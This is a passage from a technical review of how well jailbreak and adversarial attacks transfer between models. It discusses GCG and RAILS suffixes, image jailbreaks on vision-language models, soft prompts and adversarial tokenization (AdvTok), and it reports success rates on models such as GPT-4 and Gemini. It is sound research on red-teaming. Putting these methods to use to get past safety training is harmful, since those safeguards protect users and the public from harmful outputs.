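Network B holds the same information in different coordinates. Its representation is Q⁻¹φ(x), where Q is some invertible matrix, and its readout is Qᵀw. The two matrices cancel, so B computes the same function as A:

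f_B(x) = (Qᵀw) · (Q⁻¹φ(x)) = w · QQ⁻¹φ(x) = w · φ(x) = f_A(x).

This holds for every input, including one that an attacker has altered, so any attack on the input affects both networks equally.

Now suppose that the attacker adds a vector δ directly to the representation. A's output changes by w · δ. B's output becomes

(Qᵀw) · (Q⁻¹φ(x) + δ) = f_A(x) + w · Qδ,

so the attack has the same effect on both networks only if

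w · Qδ = w · δ.

For a two-dimensional example, let w = (1, 0), let φ(x) = (3, 2) for some input, and let Q turn every vector 90 degrees anticlockwise. Network A outputs 3. Network B represents the same input as (2, −3) and has the readout (0, −1), so it also outputs 3. The table shows what happens when an attacker adds the same δ to both representations.

| Added vector δ | Output of A | Output of B |
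|---|---|---|
| none | 3 | 3 |
| (1, 0) | 4 | 3 |
| (0, 1) | 3 | 2 |
| (1, −1) | 4 | 4 |

Of all vectors with length 1, (1, 0) raises A's output the most, but it has no effect on B. The vector (1, −1) works equally well on both networks. Gupta and colleagues restate their condition as wᵀQ = wᵀ, but this stricter version is necessary only if every possible δ must transfer. An attacker needs only one that does, though finding it takes some knowledge of both networks, and the resulting attack is weaker than the best attack on A alone. Shortened to length 1, (1, −1) raises each output by only about 0.71.

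### How much survives a random rotation

Gupta and colleagues next let Q be a random rotation, possibly combined with a reflection. The strongest δ of a given length against A points along w. The transfer ratio R, which is the effect on B divided by the effect on A, is then

R = (w · Qw) / |w|² = cos θ,

where θ is now the angle between w and Qw. This is the same cosine rule that Demontis and colleagues found, applied at the representation instead of the input. At the input, the two networks have identical gradients and the cosine is 1.

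A random rotation sends w in a random direction. The squared coordinates of a random vector of length 1 add up to 1, so each of the H squares averages 1/H, and a typical coordinate has a size of about 1/√H. R behaves like one such coordinate. For large H, its average size is

E|R| ≈ √(2/(πH)).

With H = 4096, the width of many models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, this is about 0.012, so the transferred attack has about 1.2% of its original strength. Half of the time, it pushes B's output in the wrong direction.

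Gupta and colleagues describe the effect as falling exponentially with H, but the average falls much more slowly. Quadrupling H only halves it. What falls exponentially is an upper bound on the chance that R exceeds a fixed size t:

P(|R| ≥ t) ≤ 2 exp(−(H − 1)t²/2).

For H = 4096, the chance of keeping even a tenth of the effect, in either direction, is below three in a billion.

### Tests on classifiers and language models

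The cleanest test used ten ResNet18 image classifiers that differed only in their random seed. All reached about 95% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Gupta and colleagues searched for a single change that would make a source network classify pictures from one class as another. Changes to the pixels worked about as well on the other networks as on the source, or slightly less well. Changes to the activations of a layer inside the network worked on the source but much less often on the others. Searching on up to seven networks at once made no clear difference. Changes at layer 1 sometimes transferred, perhaps because the networks' representations had not yet diverged much there.

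Sharing data and an architecture was therefore enough for attacks on the pixels to transfer, but not for attacks on the layers. Because the networks differed so little, this result supports the distinction between input and representation more directly than any comparison of commercial models could.

For language models, Gupta and colleagues used soft prompts, which are sequences of optimized vectors that are fed to the model in place of token embeddings and correspond to no text. They tested eight models in three groups, sorted by width because vectors from one model fit into another only if both have the same width. One group, for example, contained Llama, Mistral and Qwen models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They attacked each model five times. The soft prompts varied greatly in how well they worked on their own source model, and almost all of them failed on the others.

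This failure shows that independent models use different internal coordinates, as the theory assumes, but this is not specific to attacks. Every model learns its own table of embeddings, so the vectors for an ordinary sentence would probably also carry little meaning in an unrelated model. Gupta and colleagues also did not run a matching text attack on these eight models. For comparison, they relied on the 2023 results of Zou and colleagues, but later experiments by Meade and colleagues show that text attacks of that kind transfer unreliably.

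Soft prompts did transfer between closely related models. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama 3 model with 3 billion parameters on three different datasets and saved it at several points, which gave 13 versions including the original. Many soft prompts worked as well on another version as on their source, even when the two versions were fine-tuned on different datasets.

Gupta and colleagues compared representations of 100 samples of web text in two ways. Cosine similarity measures how closely two models' vectors for the same text point in the same direction. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) measures how closely the pattern of similarities among the samples in one model matches the pattern in the other.

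| Pair of models | Cosine similarity | CKA | Soft prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Versions of one Llama model | above 0.9 | above 0.99 | usually transfer |
| Independent models | below 0.05 | about 0.4 to 0.99 | almost never transfer |

The pairs in the bottom row closely resemble the idealized example. A rotation leaves every similarity between samples unchanged, so two models that differ only by a rotation have a CKA of 1, while their cosine similarity can be close to zero. Some independent models came near this pattern, with a CKA as high as 0.99, but soft prompts still failed between them, so a high CKA is not enough for this kind of attack to transfer. Some of the high scores may be artificial, because the formula that Gupta and colleagues print omits the usual step of subtracting the average activation. A large average that all samples share can by itself push the score towards 1.

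The successful transfer between fine-tuned versions also has more than one possible explanation. Aligned representations are a plausible one, but these versions also have nearly the same weights and share a tokenizer, pretraining data and most of their behaviour. The experiment did not vary alignment separately from these other similarities.

### Images and text in vision-language models

*Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues, 2024) is the largest test of image jailbreaks, covering more than 40 open models. In most of these models, a vision encoder turns the picture into vectors, a small network called a projector converts them into vectors the language model can process, and the language model writes the answer. An image optimized on one model always jailbroke that model but almost never worked on another. Images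 transferred no better between models that shared a vision encoder or a language model.

Optimizing one image on eight models at once produced a jailbreak that worked on all eight but on no model outside the group. The random-rotation example shows how this can happen. When H is large, the readouts of eight randomly rotated networks are almost perpendicular to one another. A vector along their sum affects each network with about 1/√8, or 35%, of the strength of an attack aimed at that network alone. A ninth network's readout is almost perpendicular to that sum too, so the attack barely affects it. In this setting, adding more source models does not help unless they resemble the target.

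Schaeffer and colleagues did find transfer between nearly identical models. On three models that started from the same weights as the source and trained on the same data plus some extra, a transferred image raised the score for harmful and helpful answers from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with about 87.5% on the source. Further training weakened transfer. An image found after one pass through the training data raised the score only from about 30% to 40% on the same model after three passes. When the source was a group of eight close relatives of the target, transfer to most targets was nearly complete.

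The exception was a model whose projector was first trained alone, before the projector and language model were trained together. No image transferred to this model, although it had started from the same weights as the others. Schaeffer and colleagues concluded that how visual information enters the language model is critical to transfer.

Gupta and colleagues build on this point by treating text as the true input of a vision-language model and a picture as something closer to a change in its activations, because each projector passes pictures to the language model in its own coordinates. They measured the projectors' output vectors and found that no two models had similar ones. When they skipped the vision encoder and projector and optimized those vectors directly against the language model, the attacks did transfer.

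They also tested text suffixes on 16 of these models, searching for each suffix on two models and then trying it without an image on the other 14. A single suffix could succeed on every request to one model and on none to another. Transfer seemed strongest between models built on the same language model, and the vision encoder made little difference. As with ordinary model families, this pattern does not support one explanation for transfer over another. Weak defences may also partly explain the high success rates, since turning a language model into a vision-language model can undo some of its safety training.

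One objection to treating pictures as representations is that both models receive exactly the same pixels, so by the plain definition a picture is an input. If two vision-language models computed the same function of pixels and text, image jailbreaks would transfer perfectly between them. Gupta and colleagues also developed their hypothesis to explain the failures from 2024, so those failures aren't independent evidence for it. Their new experiment on the vectors behind the projector is better evidence.

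Schaeffer and colleagues had suggested instead that an image gives the search too much freedom. They put the number of possible suffixes at roughly 10^100 and possible images at about 10^2,000,000. With so many options, a search can easily find an image that exploits peculiarities of one model, or of eight. Soft prompts also give the search a lot of freedom, so their failure fits this explanation too. The ResNet18 results fit it less well, because attacks on layer 1 transferred best even though the deeper layers, which have fewer activations, gave the search less freedom.

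*Gradient-based Jailbreak Images for Multimodal Fusion Models* (Rando, Korevaar and colleagues, 2024) reports results that are harder to fit into this account. The attacks targeted Chameleon, a family of Meta models that converts images into discrete tokens and processes them together with text tokens. If text tokens count as input, these image tokens should too. But attack images found on Chameleon-7B never worked on Chameleon-30B. On LLaVA-1.6, an adapter-type model, they raised the success rate from 8.8% to 10.0%, a difference of one request in 80. Three text suffixes found on Chameleon-7B had success rates of 21.3%, 41.3% and 7.5% on LLaVA-1.6.

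These failures are weaker evidence than they appear. Converting a picture into tokens blocks the gradient, so Rando and colleagues optimized their images through a smooth approximation of that step. In tests with one image per request, they used two versions of the approximation. Images from one version worked on 70.0% of requests with the approximation in place, but on none once Chameleon-7B used its real image tokenizer. Images that fail on their own unmodified source model can't show much about transfer. Images from the other version still worked on 47.5% of requests with the real tokenizer, so their failure on other models is stronger evidence. Chameleon-30B was also hard to attack in general, since the best text suffix had a success rate of only 6.3% on it.

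Image jailbreaks may be able to transfer between models. Gupta and colleagues list studies in which adversarial images transferred between vision-language models. Those attacks were designed to elicit one chosen output or toxic language in general, or they put readable content into the image. None was designed to produce a single image that would make a model comply with any request.

### Superposition and shared weaknesses

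The idealized example leaves a question open, which is why separately trained networks should respond alike to an altered input at all. Two papers from 2025 connect adversarial attacks to superposition, the packing of more features into a representation than it has dimensions. In this line of work, a feature is a property of the input that the network represents as a direction in activation space. With more features than dimensions, the directions can't all be perpendicular. If feature i has direction v_i and strength a_i, a network that reads off feature j gets

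a_j + Σ a_i (v_i · v_j), summed over all other features i.

The sum is interference from unrelated features. It stays small on ordinary inputs, where few features are active at once, but an attacker can activate many features together so that their interference adds up.

In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) show that in a simple linear network the best input attack depends only on the angles between these directions. Suppose that three features share two dimensions and an attacker wants to push the network from class 1 towards class 2 by raising the unrelated feature 3. Each unit of feature 3 shifts the balance towards class 2 by v_3 · (v_2 − v_1). If v_1 is at 0 degrees, v_2 at 90 degrees and v_3 at 120 degrees, the shift is +1.37 and the attack helps. In another network with v_3 at −30 degrees, the shift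 is −1.37, so the same attack pushes the network towards class 1. Rotating all three directions together doesn't change the shift, because a rotation preserves angles.

Stevinson and colleagues tested this in small networks that had to identify the strongest of several classes. For each of three kinds of training data, they compared 45 pairs of networks that differed only in their random seed.

| Relations among the inputs in the training data | Resulting arrangement of features | Attacks that transfer |
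|---|---|---|
| Independent | varies from network to network | 5% |
| Active in pairs | partly fixed | 33% |
| Neighbours in a cycle often active together | nearly the same in every network | 98% |

The top row separates two explanations for transfer that are normally hard to tell apart, shared data and shared representations. Both networks in each pair learned from the same kind of data and solved the task with more than 95% accuracy, yet attacks hardly ever transferred between them. Shared data led to transfer only when correlations in the data forced the networks into similar arrangements. In these small networks, then, the two explanations are compatible, because shared data causes transfer by making the representations similar.

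The evidence from realistic networks is less direct. In image classifiers with a deliberately narrow layer, Stevinson and colleagues could largely predict from the interference pattern how an attack would affect classes other than the two it targeted. The correlation on CIFAR-10 was 0.89 when the layer had two dimensions, but only 0.16 when it had ten, one for each class. Networks trained from different seeds also developed similar interference patterns. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient but not necessary to make a network vulnerable.

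In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) make the stronger claim that superposition may be the main cause of adversarial examples. They found that increasing superposition made toy networks more vulnerable to attack, and that training the networks to resist attacks reduced superposition. In ResNet18, they could test only the second effect, using an indirect measure of superposition. They list transfer among the phenomena that superposition could explain, but they did not measure transfer.

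Packing features tightly would be useful in language models. Llama 3 8B, for example, uses vectors with 4,096 dimensions to score more than 128,000 possible tokens. But neither paper tests text attacks, so extending these results to jailbreaks is still conjecture.

### Where text attacks fall

Real models do not compute identical functions, and this weakens the prediction that input attacks transfer. Let e(x) = f_B(x) − f_A(x) be the difference between two models' outputs. If an attack changes the input from x to x′, then

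f_B(x′) − f_B(x) = f_A(x′) − f_A(x) + e(x′) − e(x).

The attack has the same effect on both models only if e is about the same before and after the change. Training on similar data tends to keep e small on ordinary inputs, but an attack moves the input away from these. The toy networks agreed on nearly all ordinary inputs, yet their attacks transferred only 5% of the time. A slightly altered photograph is still close to the pictures both classifiers learned from, but a nonsensical suffix resembles very little in a language model's training text, so two language models are less likely to respond to it alike. The theory therefore allows text jailbreaks to transfer but doesn't predict how often they will.

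If x is the string the attacker sends, the tokenizer is the first step in computing φ(x), so two models with different tokenizers could in principle still compute the same function of x. But a suffix that works because of the source model's own token vectors is much like a soft prompt that can be written as text, whereas a jailbreak in readable prose is closer to a true attack on the input.

Text attacks thus lie between the theory's two cases, and exactly where depends on the attack. This would explain why a shared tokenizer was not enough for suffixes to transfer between the 7B and 13B versions of Llama 2, or for Gubri and colleagues' number-forcing suffixes to transfer. Each model still turns the same tokens into its own vectors. The theory and the tokenizer explanation both suggest that changing the tokenizer should harm nonsensical suffixes more than readable ones, so confirming that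 prediction would not favour either.

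## Experiments on models with matching and differing tokenizers

If the tokenizer explanation is right, a suffix should transfer better when the target model splits it into the same tokens as the source model. Suffixes failed to transfer between Llama 2 7B and 13B, which share a tokenizer. A shared tokenizer is therefore not enough on its own, though it could still help. Two studies, from 2025 and 2026, conclude that tokenizers strongly affect transfer, but the models in both studies also differed in other ways.

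### Suffixes that lengthen a model's reasoning

*Excessive Reasoning Attack on Reasoning LLMs* (Si, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses GCG to find suffixes that make reasoning models write more intermediate steps before they answer, which makes them slower and more expensive to run. The results are easier to interpret than those for jailbreaks, because maths problems shouldn't trigger refusals and counting output tokens doesn't require a judge.

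The two source models were small models that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, had trained to imitate its large reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. One began as a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and the other as a Qwen model with 7 billion. Si and colleagues added suffixes from each model to school-level maths problems and gave the resulting prompts to four larger models. The table shows the change in the average length of the whole output. The normal lengths are the lengths with suffixes minus the reported changes.

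| Target model | Normal length (tokens) | Suffixes from Llama | Suffixes from Qwen | Advantage of Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini (OpenAI, 2024) | 456 | +297 | +647 | 350 |
| o3-mini (OpenAI, 2025) | 385 | +245 | +596 | 351 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | 1,269 | −87 | +260 | 347 |
| QwQ-32B (Qwen, 2025) | 2,149 | −157 | +657 | 814 |

Only the Qwen suffixes lengthened the output of R1 and QwQ. Si and colleagues suggest that this is because both models use Qwen's tokenizer. This is very likely right for QwQ, whose model card (*QwQ-32B*) lists Qwen2.5-32B as its base. The *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) describes one vocabulary for all Qwen2.5 models, with 151,643 regular tokens. The explanation is probably wrong for R1. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) says that DeepSeek built its own tokenizer for V3, with a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, and R1 most likely uses that one.

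The last column of the table is also hard to reconcile with the tokenizer explanation. The Qwen suffixes had an advantage of about 350 tokens on R1 and on OpenAI's two models, so the advantage on R1 doesn't need a separate explanation. Suffixes from Qwen may be stronger in general. With sampled answers, they added 1,212 tokens to the average output of their own source model, while the Llama suffixes added 884 on theirs.

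The advantage was about 460 tokens larger on QwQ than on the other models, but QwQ also writes the longest answers. Its extra advantage disappears when measured as a share of normal answer length. The Qwen suffixes lengthened QwQ's output by less than a third, while they more than doubled the output of both OpenAI models.

Even if the effect on QwQ is real, QwQ and the Qwen source model have more in common than a tokenizer. *LLM Encoder vs. Decoder* (2025) describes the source model as Qwen2.5-7B fine-tuned on 800,000 examples of R1's behaviour. QwQ and the source model differ in size, so they can't have the same weights, but they have the same developer and architecture and probably much of the same pretraining data. Both source models learned from R1's responses, but the Llama suffixes failed to lengthen R1's output, so a suffix does not automatically transfer from a student to its teacher.

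Si and colleagues drew only 50 problems for the experiment and reported no results for random suffixes on the four target models. None of the targets shared the Llama model's tokenizer. If Llama suffixes had done better than Qwen suffixes on such a target, the evidence that the tokenizer affects transfer would be much stronger.

### Searching with several tokenizers at once

GCG can combine source models only if they share a vocabulary. Nurlanov, Schmidt and Bernard (2026) avoid this limit in *Jailbreaking LLMs Without Gradients or Priors* with RAILS, a gradient-free search method. RAILS randomly changes a suffix and scores each candidate string under every source model's own tokenizer, so a single search can cover Llama 2, Vicuna and Qwen.

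RAILS jailbroke Llama 2 on 90.2% of requests, compared with 43.9% for GCG. The gain came mostly from keeping a varied set of candidates from the whole search and choosing among them afterwards, rather than from the search itself. With equal computing budgets and one suffix per request, a basic version of RAILS reached 42% and GCG 45%.

Nurlanov and colleagues report transfer success rates of 82.9% on GPT-3.5 Turbo, 22.0% on GPT-4 Turbo and 51.2% on Gemini Pro, all closed models from 2023 or 2024. They attribute these results mainly to cross-tokenizer optimization and support the claim with two measurements.

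The first is vocabulary overlap, the share of model i's tokens that also exist in model j's vocabulary:

|V_i ∩ V_j| / |V_i|.

The measure is directional, because the two vocabularies may differ in size. About 99% of the tokens in the vocabulary of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are also in Qwen's, but only 66% of Qwen's are in theirs. The *Qwen Technical Report* (2023) explains that Qwen's developers started from cl100k, OpenAI's published vocabulary, and added Chinese characters and words, along with some from other languages. The mean overlap over all 30 ordered pairs of six tokenizers is 49.0%.

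The second measurement, suffix token consistency, applies the same idea to one string. T_i stands for the tokens that model i's tokenizer produces from a suffix, and the consistency is

|T_i ∩ T_j| / |T_i|.

For example, Llama 3 splits *UNBELIEVABLY* into UN · BEL · IE · V · AB · LY, and Gemma 2 splits it into UN · BEL · IEV · AB · LY. Four pieces appear in both lists, so Llama 3's consistency with Gemma 2 is 4/6 (67%), and Gemma 2's consistency with Llama 3 is 4/5 (80%).

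Mean consistency was 84.0% for suffixes found on several models at once and 81.1% for suffixes found on one model. Nurlanov and colleagues conclude that searching on several models leads to shared adversarial patterns that persist when the tokenizer changes.

The contrast between 49.0% and 84.0% is weak evidence for this. Much of the difference between two vocabularies is in tokens that suffixes seldom use, such as Qwen's added Chinese words, while nearly all vocabularies include common English fragments and punctuation. Even the single-model suffixes, which were developed with only one tokenizer, reached 81.1%. Ordinary English sentences might score as high, and measuring them would show how much of the 84.0% is specific to attacks.

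Most of the relevant difference, between 84.0% and 81.1%, comes from Baichuan2's tokenizer, which counts towards both averages even though Baichuan2 was neither a source nor a target in the transfer tests. Without it, the averages are 88.9% and 87.9%. Qwen's and Llama 3's tokens were 100% consistent with those of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for both kinds of suffix, while Llama 2's were 84% consistent for the multi-model suffixes and 86% for the others. More consistent tokens therefore can't explain why the multi-model suffixes transferred better to GPT-3.5.

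Nurlanov and colleagues found their suffixes on Llama 2. Longer suffixes worked best on that model, but shorter ones transferred better to the closed models. One reason they suggest is that a long suffix fits peculiarities of the source model's tokenization. For example, if each token independently had an 86% chance of reappearing under the target's tokenizer, a five-token suffix would survive intact 47% of the time and a ten-token suffix 22% of the time.

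But a longer suffix also makes it easier for the search to fit other features of the source model, including its attention patterns, which Nurlanov and colleagues mention. Vicuna could help separate these causes because it has the same tokenizer as Llama 2. If long suffixes lost as much of their effect on Vicuna as on GPT-3.5, tokenization would not be the main cause of the loss.

### What drives transfer to the closed models

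Nurlanov and colleagues tried nine combinations of source models. All 27 success rates they list match a whole number of requests out of 41, so the test set apparently contained 41 requests. The table shows how many of these each target answered harmfully.

| Source models | Different tokenizers | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo | Gemini Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 1 | 21 | 4 | 2 |
| Qwen | 1 | 29 | 4 | 9 |
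| Llama 2 | 1 | 28 | 6 | 13 |
| Llama 3 | 1 | 21 | 6 | 9 |
| Llama 2, Vicuna | 1 | 29 | 5 | 14 |
| Vicuna, Qwen | 2 | 32 | 5 | 14 |
| Llama 2, Qwen | 2 | 32 | 6 | 19 |
| Llama 2, Vicuna, Qwen | 2 | 34 | 5 | 21 |
| Llama 3, Vicuna, Qwen | 3 | 25 | 9 | 17 |

The main evidence for the claim about tokenizers is the difference between the last two rows. With Llama 3 in place of Llama 2, success on GPT-4 rose from 12.2% to 22.0%, or from five requests to nine. Nurlanov and colleagues describe this as adding a model with a different tokenizer, though it replaced one model with another. In the case most favourable to the claim, the same five requests succeeded both times and four more succeeded only with Llama 3. Even then, if the swap had no real effect, all four changes would go in the same direction one time in eight.

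The same swap reduced transfer to the other two targets, from 82.9% to 61.0% on GPT-3.5 (nine fewer successful requests) and from 51.2% to 41.5% on Gemini (four fewer). The three headline rates therefore come from two different combinations of source models.

The results for OpenAI's models are especially hard to explain by tokenizers, because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 share one. If the new suffixes had suited that tokenizer better, both models should have become easier to break, but only one did; the other became harder to break. The swap also added less variety than the last combination's three tokenizers suggest, because Llama 3 and Qwen split the multi-model suffixes into the same tokens. In practice, that combination had only two ways of splitting a suffix.

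Other rows support the claim better. Adding Vicuna, which has the same tokenizer, to Llama 2 gained one request on GPT-3.5 and one on Gemini. Adding Qwen instead, which has a different tokenizer, gained four on GPT-3.5 and six on Gemini. Nurlanov and colleagues expect this pattern, but Qwen also differs in its training data and safety training, and alone it was a better source than Vicuna for both targets.

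The advantage also depends on which source models are already in use. Adding either Llama 2 or Qwen to Vicuna raised the count on Gemini from 2 to 14. Adding Llama 2 to Vicuna and Qwen introduced no new tokenizer but raised the count by seven, as much as adding Qwen to Vicuna and Llama 2 did. In these tests, more varied source models helped on GPT-3.5 and Gemini, but the results don't show that the different tokenizers were the reason.

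Vocabulary overlap doesn't predict the results from single source models either. The vocabulary of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 contains 78% of Llama 3's tokens, 66% of Qwen's and 54% of Llama 2's. But on GPT-3.5, suffixes from Llama 3 did worse than those from Qwen and Llama 2, and tied with Vicuna's for last place. Llama 2 and Vicuna have the same overlap with every target because they share a tokenizer, but suffixes from Llama 2 succeeded on 31.7% of requests to Gemini and those from Vicuna on 4.9%.

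The difficulty of breaking the source model fits the results on two of the three targets better. RAILS needed an average of 12 rounds of search for its first success on Vicuna, 22 on Qwen, 61 on Llama 3 and 173 on Llama 2. In the same order, the counts on Gemini are 2, 9, 9 and 13. The counts on GPT-4 also never fall as the source becomes harder to break. Overcoming strong safety training may yield suffixes that also work on other well-defended models. But the pattern does not hold on GPT-3.5, there are only four source models, and Meade and colleagues saw no such benefit from well-defended sources when they used GCG.

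### Changing only the tokenizer

A controlled experiment would compare models that differ only in their tokenizers. Yuan, Zheng and colleagues (2020) came closest, though with much older models. In *On the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks against Neural Text Classifier*, they trained classifiers to label news articles and film reviews, and attacked them by replacing words with synonyms. Across 63 models, they varied one factor at a time: the architecture, type of token, word vectors or number of layers.

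For each target, Yuan and colleagues first measured transfer between two copies that differed only in their random starting weights, then measured how much lower transfer was when another factor changed. With one attack method on the news articles, changing the type of token lowered transfer by 28.6 percentage points, and changing the architecture lowered it by 19.7. Changing the word vectors lowered it by 8.5 points, and changing the number of layers by 6.6. The type of token had the largest effect on both datasets and with both attack methods.

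Pretraining confounds that ranking. The models that use subwords, as language models do today, were all BERT or its relatives, which had been pretrained on large amounts of text. Most of the smaller networks had not. Comparing models that use whole words with models that use single characters avoids this problem because neither group in the table had any pretraining. The word models started with random word vectors.

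| Attacks found on | Success on word models | Success on character models |
|---|---|---|
| Word models | 45.7% | 21.4% |
| Character models | 26.1% | 38.6% |

A table like this can separate the effect of matching tokens from two other effects, the strength of the source's attacks and the weakness of the target. Suppose that the success rate from source i to target j is

T_ij = s_i + v_j + m if i and j use the same tokens, and T_ij = s_i + v_j if they don't,

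where s_i is the strength of attacks from the source, v_j is the vulnerability of the target and m is the benefit of matching. The first two terms cancel in

m = ½[(T_AA − T_AB) + (T_BB − T_BA)].

For the word and character models, this gives

m = ½[(45.7 − 21.4) + (38.6 − 26.1)] = 18.4 points.

Matching tokens clearly mattered for these classifiers. The result may not carry over to adversarial suffixes on chat models, because words and characters differ far more than two subword tokenizers do, and because the classifiers had no safety training. But unlike the later experiments, this one included every kind of token among both the source and target models.

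Altıntaş and colleagues trained fourteen language models with different tokenizers, and among modern language models these come closest to meeting the requirements. Any token that several vocabularies share was given the same starting vector in each model. The researchers tested the models on about 5,000 questions containing typos, accents, unusual formatting and similar changes, and measured what share of its normal accuracy each model lost. These changes imitate real users and are not attacks, but the results show that a tokenizer alone can determine how a model reacts to unusual text. Thirteen of the models lost between 51% and 61% of their accuracy on decorative Unicode lettering. The fourteenth, which used the tokenizer of the multilingual model XGLM, lost only 11%, because that tokenizer converts such characters to plain ones before splitting the text.

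Altıntaş and colleagues also trained four models on equal amounts of text, and concluded that unequal amounts of training text could not explain the differences in robustness. Model size made little difference either. With the Llama 3.2 tokenizer, the average loss was 26% at both 300 million and one billion parameters, and 22% at seven billion. Researchers would have to give all of these models the same safety training before using them to study jailbreaks.

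The alternative is to start with a chat model that already refuses harmful requests and replace its tokenizer. *Zero-Shot Tokenizer Transfer* (2024) does this with a second network that predicts an embedding vector for each new token. Once trained for a base model, this network also works for its fine-tuned versions. *Training-Free Tokenizer Transplantation via Orthogonal Matching Pursuit* (2025) reconstructs the new vectors from the old embedding table without any training. Both methods leave the model's layers unchanged, which is useful for a controlled test, but the new vectors are only approximations, so the model may become less capable.

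Further training can recover most of the performance lost when a model's tokenizer changes. *Model-Aware Tokenizer Transfer* (2025) added more than 80,000 tokens for Ukrainian to a Gemma 3 model with 12 billion parameters. After a few hours of training, the model scored 77.27 on one group of tasks, down from 78.18 before the change, and 11.81 on another, down from 12.68.

Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2026) made a far more drastic swap in *One Byte, One Token*, cutting the vocabulary of Qwen3.8-27B from 248,320 entries to 384, enough for every possible byte and some special symbols. They kept the model's layer structure and trained all its weights further, which took 178.6 hours on eight GPUs. On tests of mathematics, programming and general knowledge, most differences from the original were within the margin of error. The model lost four to six points on a Chinese exam and, when it answered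 without reasoning first, on following instructions.

The further training involved in such a swap also alters the model's other weights, so the experiment needs a control, a copy of the original model that keeps its tokenizer but receives the same further training. Researchers would first check that all the copies still refuse harmful requests about equally often, since a swap that weakened refusals would make the models with the new tokenizer easier to break. They would then search for suffixes on a model with each tokenizer, test them on separately trained copies with each tokenizer, and calculate m with the formula above.

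The test would also need many more than 41 requests. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference between two success rates near 50%, researchers need about 400 requests for each rate. They should also repeat each search, as Meade and colleagues did.

Retokenization is an easier but partial test, because it feeds the model a split it rarely saw in training. With a true swap, each model would receive the split it was trained on. If m were close to zero for nonsensical suffixes, tokenizer mismatch could not be a major reason these suffixes fail to transfer, at least between models that are otherwise so similar. A large m would be strong evidence that the mismatch itself reduces transfer, because the models' training data and layers would be nearly the same in every comparison.

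## Attacks that exploit how text is split into tokens

Retokenization changes how a text is split into tokens without changing the text or the model. If a model reliably refuses a request under one split and complies under another, the split must be the cause.

### The same request in different pieces

Geh, Shao and Van den Broeck (2025), in *Adversarial Tokenization*, searched for token splits that make a model comply with a request. Like GCG, their method, AdvTok, tries to make the model open its reply by agreeing, but it adds nothing to the request. It moves step by step between neighbouring splits of the same text, choosing ones that make this opening more likely.

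The tests covered three small chat models from 2024. GPT-4o mini graded each response for harmfulness from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as a success. The table shows the results on AdvBench.

| Model | Canonical split | AdvTok | GCG suffix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 (1 billion parameters) | 1.1% | 23.7% | 7.2% |
| Gemma 2 (2 billion) | 0.6% | 6.1% | 20.1% |
| OLMo 2 (7 billion) | 0.3% | 10.8% | 1.3% |

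AdvTok raised the attack success rate by 22.6 percentage points on Llama 3, 5.6 on Gemma 2 and 10.5 on OLMo 2. On another set of 100 requests, it raised the rate from 5.1% to 39.4% on Llama 3, but only from 0.1% to 1.4% on Gemma 2. The models differ in size, training and vocabulary, so these results can't show why the attack worked less well on Gemma 2.

An adversarial split can also strengthen other jailbreaks. On OLMo 2, AutoDAN, which surrounds the request with additional text, succeeded 18.5% of the time alone and 55.1% of the time when the request had an adversarial split. On Llama 3, the combination succeeded only 6.2% of the time, far less often than AdvTok alone. Geh and colleagues suggest that Llama 3's safety training may have included known jailbreaks, in which case the surrounding text would make the attack easier to recognize.

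### Why meaning survives when refusal doesn't

A request split into unusual tokens is useful to an attacker only if the model can still interpret it. Zheng and colleagues found that models usually can, even when every character is a separate token. With that split, Qwen-2.5-7B kept 90.8% of its normal performance, Llama-3.1-8B 79.4% and OLMo-2-7B 62.0%. Some unusual splits even improve performance. Splitting ten-digit numbers into groups of three from the right, as people write them, raised Llama's accuracy at adding and subtracting them from 36.5% to 70.2%.

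Models apparently treat an odd split as a spelling mistake. Zheng and colleagues asked the base and chat versions of Llama-3.1-8B to repeat oddly split words, and both succeeded more than 90% of the time. They then showed each model two versions of a word, one misspelled and one spelled correctly but oddly split, and asked which was misspelled. The base model chose correctly 48.2% of the time and the chat model 55.8%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

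A base model continues a document, so it tends to imitate the supposed mistakes and produce garbled text. Supervised fine-tuning removes most of this problem, apparently because it separates the user's turn from the model's. When Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned a small Llama model without a chat template, 7.0% of the words in its answers were common English words, compared with 78.6% with the template.

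Geh and colleagues attribute the gap between comprehension and refusal to the amount of training behind each. Pretraining is so extensive that knowledge of a word spreads to many of the pieces it can be split into, while safety training uses far less data, all of it split in the canonical way. In a test with a single harmful request, Llama 3's compliance roughly rose and then fell as the splits moved further from the canonical one. This fits the explanation if refusal weakens before comprehension does, but one request is little evidence.

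### How a split suppresses refusal

Wolf, Kudriashov and Vaintrob (2026), in *Retokenization Reveals the Gap Between Semantics and Behavior*, began with the smallest possible change, cutting one token in two. They used the base version of OLMo-2-7B, which has no safety training, and twenty harmless sentences. These allowed 526 single cuts. For each cut they measured

Δ = log p(continuation | canonical split) − log p(continuation | altered split),

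where the continuation is a fixed text that follows the sentence. The unit is the nat, which means that the logarithm is natural. The median Δ was +0.11, so a typical cut reduced the probability of the continuation to e^(−0.11), or about 90% of its original value. In 39.2% of cases the cut made the continuation more likely. The largest Δ was 4.02, which leaves about 1.8% of the original probability. It came from cutting *river* into *riv* and *er* in a sentence about a river that had carved a canyon.

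Most cuts are nearly harmless, but a few are very disruptive, and it's hard to predict which. The sentence a cut belonged to explained 17.9% of the variance in Δ. Adding seven properties of the cut, such as its position and how common the token is, raised this only to 21.0%.

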